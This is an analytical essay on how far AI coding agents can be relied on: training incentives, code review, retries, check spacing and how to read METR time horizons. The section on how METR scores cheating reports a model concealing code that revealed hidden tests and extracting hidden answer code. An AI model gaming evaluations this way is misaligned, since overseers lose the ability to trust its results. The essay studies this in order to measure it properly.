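One explanation for the weakness is how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. A program can score thousands of attempts at a maths problem or a coding task quickly and cheaply, but a maintainer would need years to read thousands of pull requests.

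A score based on tests also can't distinguish between two solutions that both pass. If one version of the export reuses the product's permission check and another copies it, both get full marks, so training on that score doesn't steer the model towards reusing the check. It could even steer the model towards copying, if copying leads to passing code slightly more often.

Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vaguely defined or slow to appear. METR's August study found little connection between passing the tests and the quality of everything the tests didn't check. According to Newsroom America, an OpenAI blog post reports that the company's models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original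 suite.

But employees' tasks are also often vaguer than test tasks and depend more on inside knowledge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need for mechanical scoring steers benchmark designers towards clear-cut tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes a similar caveat from METR, that automatic scoring reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". Models could therefore do better on benchmarks than in real work even if developers had trained them equally on both.

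How easily a program can check the work also doesn't predict success very well within one company. At OpenAI, agents working alone completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, even though code is usually easier to test than monitoring. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter or more routine, so this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, but it shows that other things affect success too.

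None of these studies varied the training, so none can show that training is the cause. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for passing tests plus a quality score, and having maintainers review the work of both. Another language model could judge quality to produce the score. METR suggested in August 2025 that if such judges work well, the gap is less likely to be a lasting obstacle. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed in quality at almost equal test scores, which suggests that developers can improve quality without raising test scores.

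### Standards that nobody stated

Another possible explanation is that the agents could have met the reviewers' standards if someone had told them what to aim for. METR thinks better prompting could likely resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project conventions. Many of the faults in the August study are of this kind, since a reviewer could write "you forgot to add documentation" and the agent could add it.

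The reviews of human work also support this reading. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so even a careful author couldn't have known exactly what would satisfy them. Yet they judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over details.

OpenAI makes a related point about benchmarks built from open-source issues. People wrote the issues to collaborate, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. The tests can also be too strict, because people wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Unstated standards can thus count against an agent in automatic scoring as well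 as in human review.

However, unstated standards can't explain every rejection. Maintainers rejected some changes because the changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which an agent should know to avoid without being told. Agents could also have found many of the conventions themselves. In the August study, METR chose well-documented projects with public discussions, and its staff read every issue to make sure that it required no private knowledge. An agent that adds a function to a library can see how the neighbouring functions are documented and tested, so if it doesn't follow their example, the request isn't the main problem.

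### Separating poor judgement from missing information

Researchers could test which reading is right by giving the same tasks to two groups of agents. One group would get only the original request, and the other would also get the reviewers' standards in writing. Maintainers would then review all the work without knowing which group it came from. If the written standards raised acceptance from 40% to nearly the 68% that human changes achieved, missing information would explain most of the gap. If acceptance barely rose, the agents would lack the skill or judgement to meet standards they knew.

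The reviewers would have to write their standards before they saw any results, and in general terms, so that the agent still had to use its own judgement. For example, "Reuse existing code where it does the job" tests whether the agent notices that a permission check exists and applies to the export. It wouldn't have to notice either if the standard were "Use the existing permission check in the export".

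Engineers who are new to the project should attempt the same tasks under both conditions, also without feedback. If written standards help the newcomers and the agents equally, the original requests were incomplete. If the newcomers produce acceptable work with the standards and the agents still don't, the cause lies with the agents. About 95 tasks per group, the number of issues METR's March study covered, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 60%.

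A further test could check whether a model can recognize good work even when it doesn't produce it. Researchers would show the model two finished changes, one that maintainers had accepted and one they had rejected for its quality, and ask which is better. If it usually chooses correctly but writes changes like the rejected one, telling it to review its own work might help. Such a review would do little for a model that can't tell the two apart.

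Scoring philosophical arguments is close to this second test, because the model has the whole argument in front of it and doesn't have to write anything. Missing project knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain poor results. They could still reflect a difference in taste, since the human raters' scores are treated as correct. How well the raters agree with one another limits how well any model can do.

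### Reviewing a long result

The same precautions help someone who only wants to know whether one agent's first attempt was good enough. The developer should write down her criteria before she sees the export, because afterwards she may excuse faults she would have rejected beforehand or object to choices she never cared about. She might require that only administrators can download invoices, that an export of 200,000 invoices finishes, and that the code doesn't use the old reporting module. She can list documentation and naming separately, as things to fix before release, and decide that column order won't count against the agent.

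She should give these criteria to the agent too, unless she wants to find out how well it guesses them. She should not show it the exact test cases, because it may then write code that handles only those.

The reviewer shouldn't know who wrote the work. In a small team, a colleague can remove the author's name and the agent's closing message, and mix the export with one or two features that people wrote. The human-written features show how strict the reviewer is, as the 47 merged changes did in METR's study. If the reviewer would reject a third of the team's own finished work, one rejection is weak evidence about the agent. If the style reveals the author, the reviewer can at least record a decision on each criterion before discussing the work with anyone.

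Finally, the developer should record how many minutes people spend making the result usable, including time spent reading it and explaining what is wrong. Pass-or-fail results can rank two attempts in the wrong order. One export might pass every test but depend on the reporting module and take four hours to rebuild. Another might fail a test because of a date format that she can correct in ten minutes.

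It also helps to note, for each fault, whether the request mentioned the criterion. If most of the repair time goes into criteria she never mentioned, she can add them to the next request. A longer request probably won't save her much time if the agent already had the criteria.

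## Choosing when to check, correct and retry

The developer can check parts of the export while the agent is still working on it, correct a mistake before more code depends on it, or discard a bad attempt and run the agent again. Each option takes some of her time, and whether it helps depends on what went wrong.

### How often people step in

In September, OpenAI reported how well coding agents do the work its own researchers give them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The report doesn't define an intervention, so answering one question may count the same as rewriting the plan.

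The November account gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without help.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, the odds of success on the longer tasks were half the odds on the shorter ones. By October, that ratio had risen to a little under two-thirds, so extra length reduced the odds less than before.

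Agents completed 35% of the longer tasks alone in October. If more than half of the successes on these tasks still involved an intervention, that 35% would be less than half of all successes, and over 70% of the tasks would have succeeded in the end. This estimate is rough because OpenAI updated its methodology between the two accounts, as Naam notes, and agents may have needed less help by the autumn.

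Unaided success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with other OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows mix broad categories with single activities, so they may overlap.

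| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

All of these numbers are OpenAI's estimates about its own products. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rate would rise without any change in ability if they learned to delegate what agents do well, but the rise would understate the improvement if they delegated harder work. Interventions also make the numbers harder to interpret, because a researcher who corrects an agent early never finds out whether it would have corrected itself.

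A count of interventions doesn't show how much human work they involve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. They had eight hours of their own active time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model saved nearly half of the human time on this one task.

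### Matching the response to the fault

Suppose the export leaves out cancelled invoices, and the developer wanted them included. Telling the agent to try again probably won't help, because nothing in the request would lead it to choose differently. If the export failed because the agent mistyped a column name, a second run might well work.

| Likely cause | What points to it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
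| Chance | Fresh runs of the same request sometimes succeed | Another fresh run |
| Spoiled context | The agent repeats its own earlier mistakes, but a clean session doesn't | A fresh session with a short note on the work so far |
| Misread intention | The result works but isn't what she wanted, and fresh runs make the same choice | An answer or an example |
| Poor planning | Single pieces work, but the agent builds them in the wrong order or they don't fit together | A smaller task |

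Two or three fresh runs of the original request can help her tell these apart. If all of them omit cancelled invoices, the cause is more likely to be the request than bad luck.

When an agent misreads what a developer wants, an example often helps more than an answer. The developer could make a sample file with three invoices, one of them cancelled. The sample would show the agent the format, the columns and how to treat cancelled invoices, including details she might not have thought to mention.

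When an agent struggles with planning, a developer can ask it for one piece with a result she can check, such as a function that returns a customer's invoices between two dates. She then does some of the planning herself, which takes time and requires her to know how the pieces should fit together. If the agent fails at a small, fully specified piece in every run, it probably lacks the ability, and she needs to use a different model or write that piece herself.

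### When another run helps

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, measures the most that retrying can achieve. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently had a 50% chance of success, three runs would include at least one success 87.5% of the time. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that an agent, like GPT-5 near its 50% horizon, always succeeds on a third of tasks and always fails on another third. If it has a 50% chance per run on the rest, three runs will include a success on only 62.5% of all tasks, and more runs can't raise that above 67%.

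A failure is therefore evidence that the next run will fail too. In the same example, the first run has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the task is probably one the agent never gets right, and a second run has only a 17% chance. After two failures, a third run has a 10% chance. One retry may be worthwhile, but after two identical failures the developer should change something before trying again.

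To estimate pass@k from a batch of runs, researchers usually don't put the observed success rate into the formula, because with few runs that gives too low a figure on average. Given n runs with c successes, they calculate how often k runs drawn from the batch would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in six runs, there are 20 ways to choose three runs, and four of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 80%. Putting a success rate of one-third into the simple formula gives 70%.

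Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the successful run. If the developer can't tell which of her three exports is right, choosing one at random gives her no better chance of success than a single run.

Most real checks fall in between. Suppose a set of tests accepts every good result and also 20% of the bad ones, and she reruns the agent until something passes. If each run has a 50% chance of being good, the result she gets is good 83% of the time. If each run has a 10% chance, it is good only 36% of the time. More retries make a pass more likely without making a passing result more trustworthy. On hard tasks, where people are most tempted to keep rerunning, most of what passes may be wrong. In METR's study of merged code, maintainers would have rejected about half of the work that passed the tests.

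### Checking each part of a job

Retrying only the part that failed usually makes more sense than retrying the whole job. Suppose the export has four parts: collecting the invoices, checking permissions, writing the file and delivering it. If the agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each part right, it gets all four right 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Suppose the developer has a reliable check for each part and allows one independent retry. A part fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time, so the whole job succeeds 85% of the time (0.96⁴). The agent does 4.8 parts' worth of work on average. If she checked only the finished export and reran the whole job once when it failed, the job would succeed 65% of the time and the agent would do about 6.4 parts' worth of work on average.

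These figures depend heavily on how accurate the check is. Suppose it misses a quarter of the errors but never rejects good work. On the first attempt, 80% of parts are right, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 15% are rejected. The retry fixes 80% of the rejected parts, so each part ends up right 92% of the time and the whole job 72% of the time. The table gives rounded results for other checks.

| Errors the check misses | Whole job right | Passes every check but is wrong | Known to have failed |
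|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| A quarter | 72% | 20% | 9% |
| Half | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| All | 41% | 59% | 0% |

The third column matters more to the developer than the small loss in the second. With a reliable check, she knows about every failure and can finish the part by hand, but if the check misses a quarter of the errors, one job in five looks finished when it isn't. TechRadar reports this problem with OpenAI's agents, whose apparently completed work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

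The calculation also overstates the benefit of retries. If half of the failures occur on parts the agent can never do, a perfect check and one retry raise the whole job's chance of success to 62% rather than 85%. Four correct parts also may not make a correct export. The file writer might need dates in a different format from the one the invoice query supplies, so the developer needs to check the assembled export too.

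### A million steps without an error

MAKER, a system from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), takes this approach to an extreme. It solved the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time. The solution takes over a million moves, and one wrong move would have spoiled it.

MAKER treats every move as a separate subtask. It asks a language model for the next move several times, and adopts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, the wrong answer then wins with probability

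1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At 90% accuracy, p/(1 − p) is 9, so each additional vote in the required lead, k, makes a wrong decision about nine times rarer. With a lead of eight, the system makes a wrong decision about once in 43 million steps and completes a million steps without an error 98% of the time. This takes about ten answers per step. A task ten times as long would require a lead only about one vote larger, so Meyerson and colleagues find that k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of answers therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

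Voting takes much less work when the subtasks are small. Suppose the model gets 99% of single steps right and the system must have at least a 90% chance of finishing a million steps. If each answer covers one step, a lead of four votes is enough. If each answer covers 50 steps, only 61% of the answers are right, the required lead rises to 29, and the model has to do over 30 times as much work in total. This again assumes that all wrong answers agree. In practice, long wrong answers would often differ, so the increase would be smaller.

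Few tasks divide into steps as neatly as this puzzle. A known procedure determines every move, and each move depends only on the current position of the discs. Correct answers are also identical, so a program can count votes. Ten correct versions of an invoice query might all be written differently, so the developer would have to compare their results instead of their text.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. If the agent chooses PDF 70% of the time when the developer wants a spreadsheet, adding votes makes PDF more likely to win. Towers of Hanoi has no such choices, so MAKER's success is good evidence that small error rates needn't ruin a long task, but little evidence about errors that come from unstated intentions or poor judgement.

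### Corrections that arrive one at a time

Outside a puzzle, the developer often supplies missing details as she notices them. She asks for the export, then says it should be a spreadsheet, then adds that only administrators may use it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a model's work. The researchers split complete instructions from existing tests, including school maths problems, into pieces. The first piece gave the overall question, such as how long something will take, and each later piece added one detail. A simulated user revealed the pieces over several turns.

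The models' performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when they received an instruction in pieces, one at a time. When they received the same pieces all at once, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. Models often attempted a full answer before they had the details, then relied too much on that attempt when the details arrived.

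These were conversational models from 2025 or earlier, and they couldn't run tests that would show an early assumption was wrong. The loss for a current coding agent could be much smaller, but the mechanism would also apply to the invoice export. An agent that first builds the export for every employee may add the administrator rule as a patch, whereas it would have built the export around that rule if it had known about it from the start.

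After several corrections, the developer can try putting them into one complete request and giving it to a fresh session. This keeps her decisions but drops the early attempts that might mislead the agent. For a small correction late in the job, continuing in the same session probably takes less work, since a fresh session has to read the code again. Clarifying the request before the work begins avoids some of these corrections.

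### Repairs that break other things

Each round of corrections can also introduce new faults. Suppose the first version of the export has ten faults and the developer reports all of them. If the agent repairs 90% of the reported faults but creates a new one in 30% of its repair attempts, an average of four faults remain after the first round, one unrepaired and three new. The average falls to 1.6 after the second round and about 0.6 after the third.

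If the agent creates as many faults as it repairs, further rounds won't help. The developer can estimate whether she is near that point by counting how many of the faults in each round are new. A short list of faults isn't enough to show progress if most of them are new.

New faults can appear in places she has already checked, so after every round she should rerun all the earlier checks, not only the one for the latest repair. She should also save a copy of the code before each round so that she can go back to it. Some of the command-line agents described earlier broke a working web scraper while correcting a small formatting flaw. With a saved copy, an agent that makes this mistake loses only one round of work.

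Other damage doesn't show up in tests. Five rounds of corrections might leave the export with five special cases where one general rule would have done, or with two copies of the same permission check. Each patch passes the tests, but the code becomes harder to change, so the next repair takes longer and is more likely to break something. The 30% in the example would then rise each round. A developer who sees this may do better to return to a clean version and ask for all five corrections together.

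### Outside feedback and self-review

Having an agent review its own work requires almost nothing from the developer, and it can catch slips such as a forgotten file or overlooked instruction. It is much less useful for catching misunderstandings, because the agent reviews its work with the same misunderstanding. If the agent wrongly believes that "invoices" excludes cancelled ones, it will write tests that exclude them, and the tests will pass.

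Outside feedback gives the agent information it lacks. In Serval's ledger experiment, the model never corrected a wrong count by itself but recovered almost at once when messages supplied the true one. The task was artificial and the model small, but the comparison is unusually clean because nothing else could explain the recovery. An error message from a real database or a complaint from a customer's accountant can likewise help the agent correct the export.

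A second agent can check the work without the first agent's mistakes in its context, but if it uses the same model, it may misread the request in the same way. It should see the original request and the finished work. If it also sees the first agent's explanation, it may accept the reasoning instead of testing the result.

Two agents that argue until they agree aren't necessarily more reliable either. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study, interprets MAKER as an example of a general design that divides a deep task into small claims and cross-checks them. Its main results apply to sound checks, which never certify a false claim. They don't cover debate between agents, because the messages in a debate are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong. A failed test gives an agent something definite to fix, but another agent may talk it out of a correct answer.

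The developer can measure how much a reviewer misses by planting faults in a copy of the code. If she plants 12 and the reviewer finds nine, it misses about a quarter, as in the second row of the table for the four-part job. Twelve faults give only a rough estimate, because a reviewer with a true detection rate anywhere from under half to over 90% could plausibly find nine. She should also include the kinds of fault she is worried about, because a reviewer that finds every misspelled variable may still miss a duplicate permission check.

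### How far apart to put the checks

More frequent checks catch errors sooner but interrupt the developer more often. The best spacing balances the time she spends on checks against the time she spends redoing work. Let T be the amount of work between checks, measured in hours of human time, and let each check take c minutes of her time. Let λ be the agent's hazard rate, or the number of serious errors per hour of work, and let r be the minutes of her time needed to redo each hour of work built on an error.

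Checks then cost c/T minutes per hour of work. Errors occur λ times per hour, and on average each one happens halfway between two checks, so the agent builds on it for T/2 hours. That costs λrT/2 minutes per hour of work. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (λr))

Suppose the agent has a half-life of four hours, so λ is 0.17 per hour. Each check takes the developer ten minutes, and each hour of work built on an error takes her 30 minutes to sort out. The formula gives an interval of about two hours between checks. The table shows the time she would spend checking and sorting out errors on an eight-hour job, using a slightly more exact calculation that allows for only one error between checks.

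| Work between checks | Time spent on checks | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 160 minutes | 10 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 1 hour | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 37 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 4 hours | 20 minutes | 67 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 110 minutes | 120 minutes |

The total hardly changes between two and four hours, so she doesn't need to know the hazard rate λ precisely. Because of the square root, quadrupling λ only halves the spacing. This helps because λ may not be constant, and nobody can measure it exactly for a new job.

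The ten minutes should include only the time each extra check adds, such as interrupting her own work and remembering where the agent had got to. Reading the code takes about the same total time whether she does it in one sitting or four. The two hours are how long the work would take a person, so an agent that works several times faster may finish it in half an hour.

Scheduling checks to meet a fixed reliability target would lead to a very different schedule. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Checking every 16 minutes would mean 30 checks in an eight-hour job. At ten minutes each, they would take five hours of the developer's time, which makes sense only if an error is very expensive.

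The formula spaces the checks evenly because it treats every hour as equally risky. In a real job, an undetected error becomes much more harmful at certain points, and the work should be checked before them whatever the schedule. The developer should review the permission design before other code depends on it, and the export before it touches real customers' data. Similarly, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers say agents produce low-quality work, which they have to review closely before scaling it up.

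Automatic tests take almost none of her time, so the agent can run them after every change. She can then save her own checks for what the tests can't cover, such as whether the agent has understood who the export is for.

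## Reading a published time horizon

How often the developer should check an agent depends on how often it goes wrong, and for a new model the best public evidence of that is often a time horizon. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She would have to assume several things METR didn't measure to conclude from this number that she can hand over the eight-hour invoice export in the morning and collect it finished in the evening.

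### What the 12 hours refer to

The 12 hours are how long the task would take a human, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for 12 hours. The agent might complete a 12-hour task in two or three hours.

An agent can still fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. On METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.6 succeeds on about 81% of tasks that take a person one hour and 56% of tasks that take eight.

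A longer time horizon doesn't reduce human work in proportion. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

The 12-hour estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take it literally. One of the method's main developers had no idea whether the true horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because models tend to fail the same tasks. Even so, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

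### Tasks, testers and feedback

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* treats a time horizon as a summary of one benchmark, dependent on the human times, the kind of task and the attempts available for each model. Readers therefore need to know these details to interpret a published figure.

| Question | Answer for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| At what success rate? | 50% |
| On which tasks? | Self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
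| Timed on which people? | Skilled contractors new to the task, with estimates for most tasks of eight hours or more |
| With what feedback? | The agent can run code and tests, but nobody answers questions |
| How does METR score cheating? | As a failure |

The kind of task can change a horizon more than anything else in the table. METR applied the same method to other fields and found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. An agent that has to click through the invoicing product's web pages may therefore do far worse than one that edits its code.

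Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin traced 35 of the task families in the first suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks. When METR later left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%. This addresses the concern well for most models, though not for Opus 4.6. The check can't detect training on similar problems outside the suite.

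Witkin's stronger complaint is about METR's human testers. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow tester earned more, although bonuses for success and speed worked against this. For example, if a tester earns $75 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average, the rules Witkin describes add $150 for success and another $300 for the fastest time, while taking an extra hour adds $75. The bonuses therefore gave testers good reason to hurry mainly when they thought they could be the fastest.

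METR doesn't claim that its testers represent all engineers. It accepts that the best engineers would be faster, and that different but reasonable conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than 25%. The page of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* quotes a reply from one of the METR paper's authors, who says that the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars because good tasks are expensive. That was sensible for measuring a trend over six years, but it leaves a weaker basis for telling a developer what one model will do on a given afternoon.

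### How METR scores cheating

A model can pass a task by cheating, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the way such runs were scored changed the time horizon by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

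| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first row follows METR's standard method. It may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs is less neutral than it seems, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The last row measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means.

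METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also suspects that how prompts and task instructions are worded affects how often models cheat, so the rate might differ in another company's scaffold. For the developer, 11.3 hours is the most useful figure, because she wants the export and not a passing test. But if her only check is a set of tests that the agent can read or edit, some of the runs METR counted as failures would look like successes to her.

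### How much the statistics matter

Even without cheating, a horizon depends on how METR fits the curve. In its March note on modelling choices, METR reanalyses the results for Opus 4.6 in several ways. The second row below is derived from percentages in the note, and the last two rows each cover four curve shapes.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
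| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 6 h 49 min to 7 h 51 min | 1 h 14 min to 1 h 30 min |
| Adjusted, private tasks only | 5 h 9 min to 5 h 36 min | 1 h 1 min to 1 h 11 min |

Most reasonable changes lower the 50% horizon, so 5 to 8 hours might be a better single estimate than 12. But almost all of these values lie inside the published interval, and METR warns readers not to anchor on the adjusted ones. Counting failed human attempts would raise the adjusted values by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these changes. Only about 230 tasks cover everything from one second to 30 hours, so the kinds that happen to be common at a given length have a large influence.

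METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, apparently because a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. With a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a published 80% figure adds no information beyond the 50% figure.

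### Why high-reliability horizons are weakly supported

Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May, after METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview alarmed people on social media. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't address reliability at all. Even a model whose 50% horizon is beyond what the task suite can measure has room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. METR agrees that 50% is too low for some work, and says certain jobs become worth automating at 98% or more, but it can't measure horizons at that level with its current tasks.

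Measuring a 99% time horizon requires many tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so a tester who wants to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence needs about 300 tasks of similar length without a single failure. METR also gives 300 as the number of tasks needed at each length, and they would have to be highly diverse. Faulty tasks make the measurement harder still, because if 2% of the tasks are impossible, no model can score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

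At 80% there is a further ambiguity, which a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data explored in February 2026. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An "80% horizon" could then mean either of two things:

- **Typical task:** the length at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty.
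- **Average over tasks:** the length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random.

The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance on a typical task is also the length at which its average success rate is 50%, but at 80% the two lengths differ. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, 98% on an easy one and 25% on a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its average is 68%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it, because success can't exceed 100%. The agent averages 80% only on shorter tasks.

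The difference is about an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for the average over tasks, compared with METR's 15 minutes. For the strongest model in a later comparison, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was about 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for the average, compared with METR's figure of about 42 minutes.

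The developer needs the average over tasks, since she doesn't know in advance whether her task is hard. But that alone is no reason to divide METR's figure by ten. A METR researcher replied that METR's own figure is already closer to an average over tasks, because the curve has to fit every task at a given length, hard or easy. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That seems likely to explain part of the gap, given how rough those estimates are, but the 80% horizon for one model could still plausibly be anywhere from a few minutes to over an hour.

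### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin lists the differences that METR identified: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and little changes unless the agent changes it. To see how much these differences matter, METR gave each task of a minute or longer a messiness score, with one point for each of 16 yes-or-no criteria that applied.

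Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length alone would predict. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result, because these tasks most closely resemble real engineering. The figure is a raw success rate, so it also depends on how long those tasks were. It can't be a current estimate, because the best model in the study had a horizon of under an hour.

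Agents succeeded less often on the messier half of the tasks, but Kwa and colleagues found that success improved at a similar rate in both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. However, none of the rated tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. An export with an undecided file format, an impatient customer and a reporting module that is about to be removed could easily be messier than anything in the suite.

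### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for flawed tasks and tools. By his estimate, the benchmark-based horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

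Those longer horizons, about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, are estimated from a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. An error of five points would therefore halve or double the gap. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 27 times Google's shorter horizon and 15 times OpenAI's. That four-hour horizon was measured, but it is for a rival company's model and is near the limit of METR's suite.

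#### Faster experts

METR's testers were new to the code they worked on, unlike OpenAI's researchers. Maintainers of METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, and Naam mentions a gap of up to ten times. If the companies' time estimates refer to their own staff, a nine-minute task might take a METR tester between 45 minutes and nearly three hours. Dividing by 5 to 18 reduces the OpenAI gap from 33 times to between 2 and 7, and the Google gap from 41 times to between 2 and 8. Familiarity with the code is probably the largest single cause of these gaps, but the 5-to-18 ratio comes from a handful of issues in one organization.

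#### Vaguer requests

A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose one task in ten fails at any length because the request is too vague or can't be met. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 89% of the others, which doubles the required odds of success. On a curve as shallow as the one OpenAI's data imply, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a third of its original length. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the horizon falls to an eighth, and at 20% it is zero. Naam's adjustment should already account for these tasks for OpenAI, but he describes no such adjustment for Google.

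#### Task selection

This could work in either direction, because researchers may give agents the tedious tasks that agents do well or the ones the researchers are stuck on themselves. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can score, which probably favours agents. OpenAI's success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work, so a different mix could change the average a lot. No published data show how the companies' mix compares with METR's.

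#### Different scoring

METR scores runs with a program, while OpenAI used an AI classifier. Maintainers who reviewed code that had passed its tests would have rejected about half of it. With an equally strict judge, an agent that passes the tests on every short task would have a success rate of about 50%, so it would have no 80% horizon. It isn't clear how strict OpenAI's classifier is.

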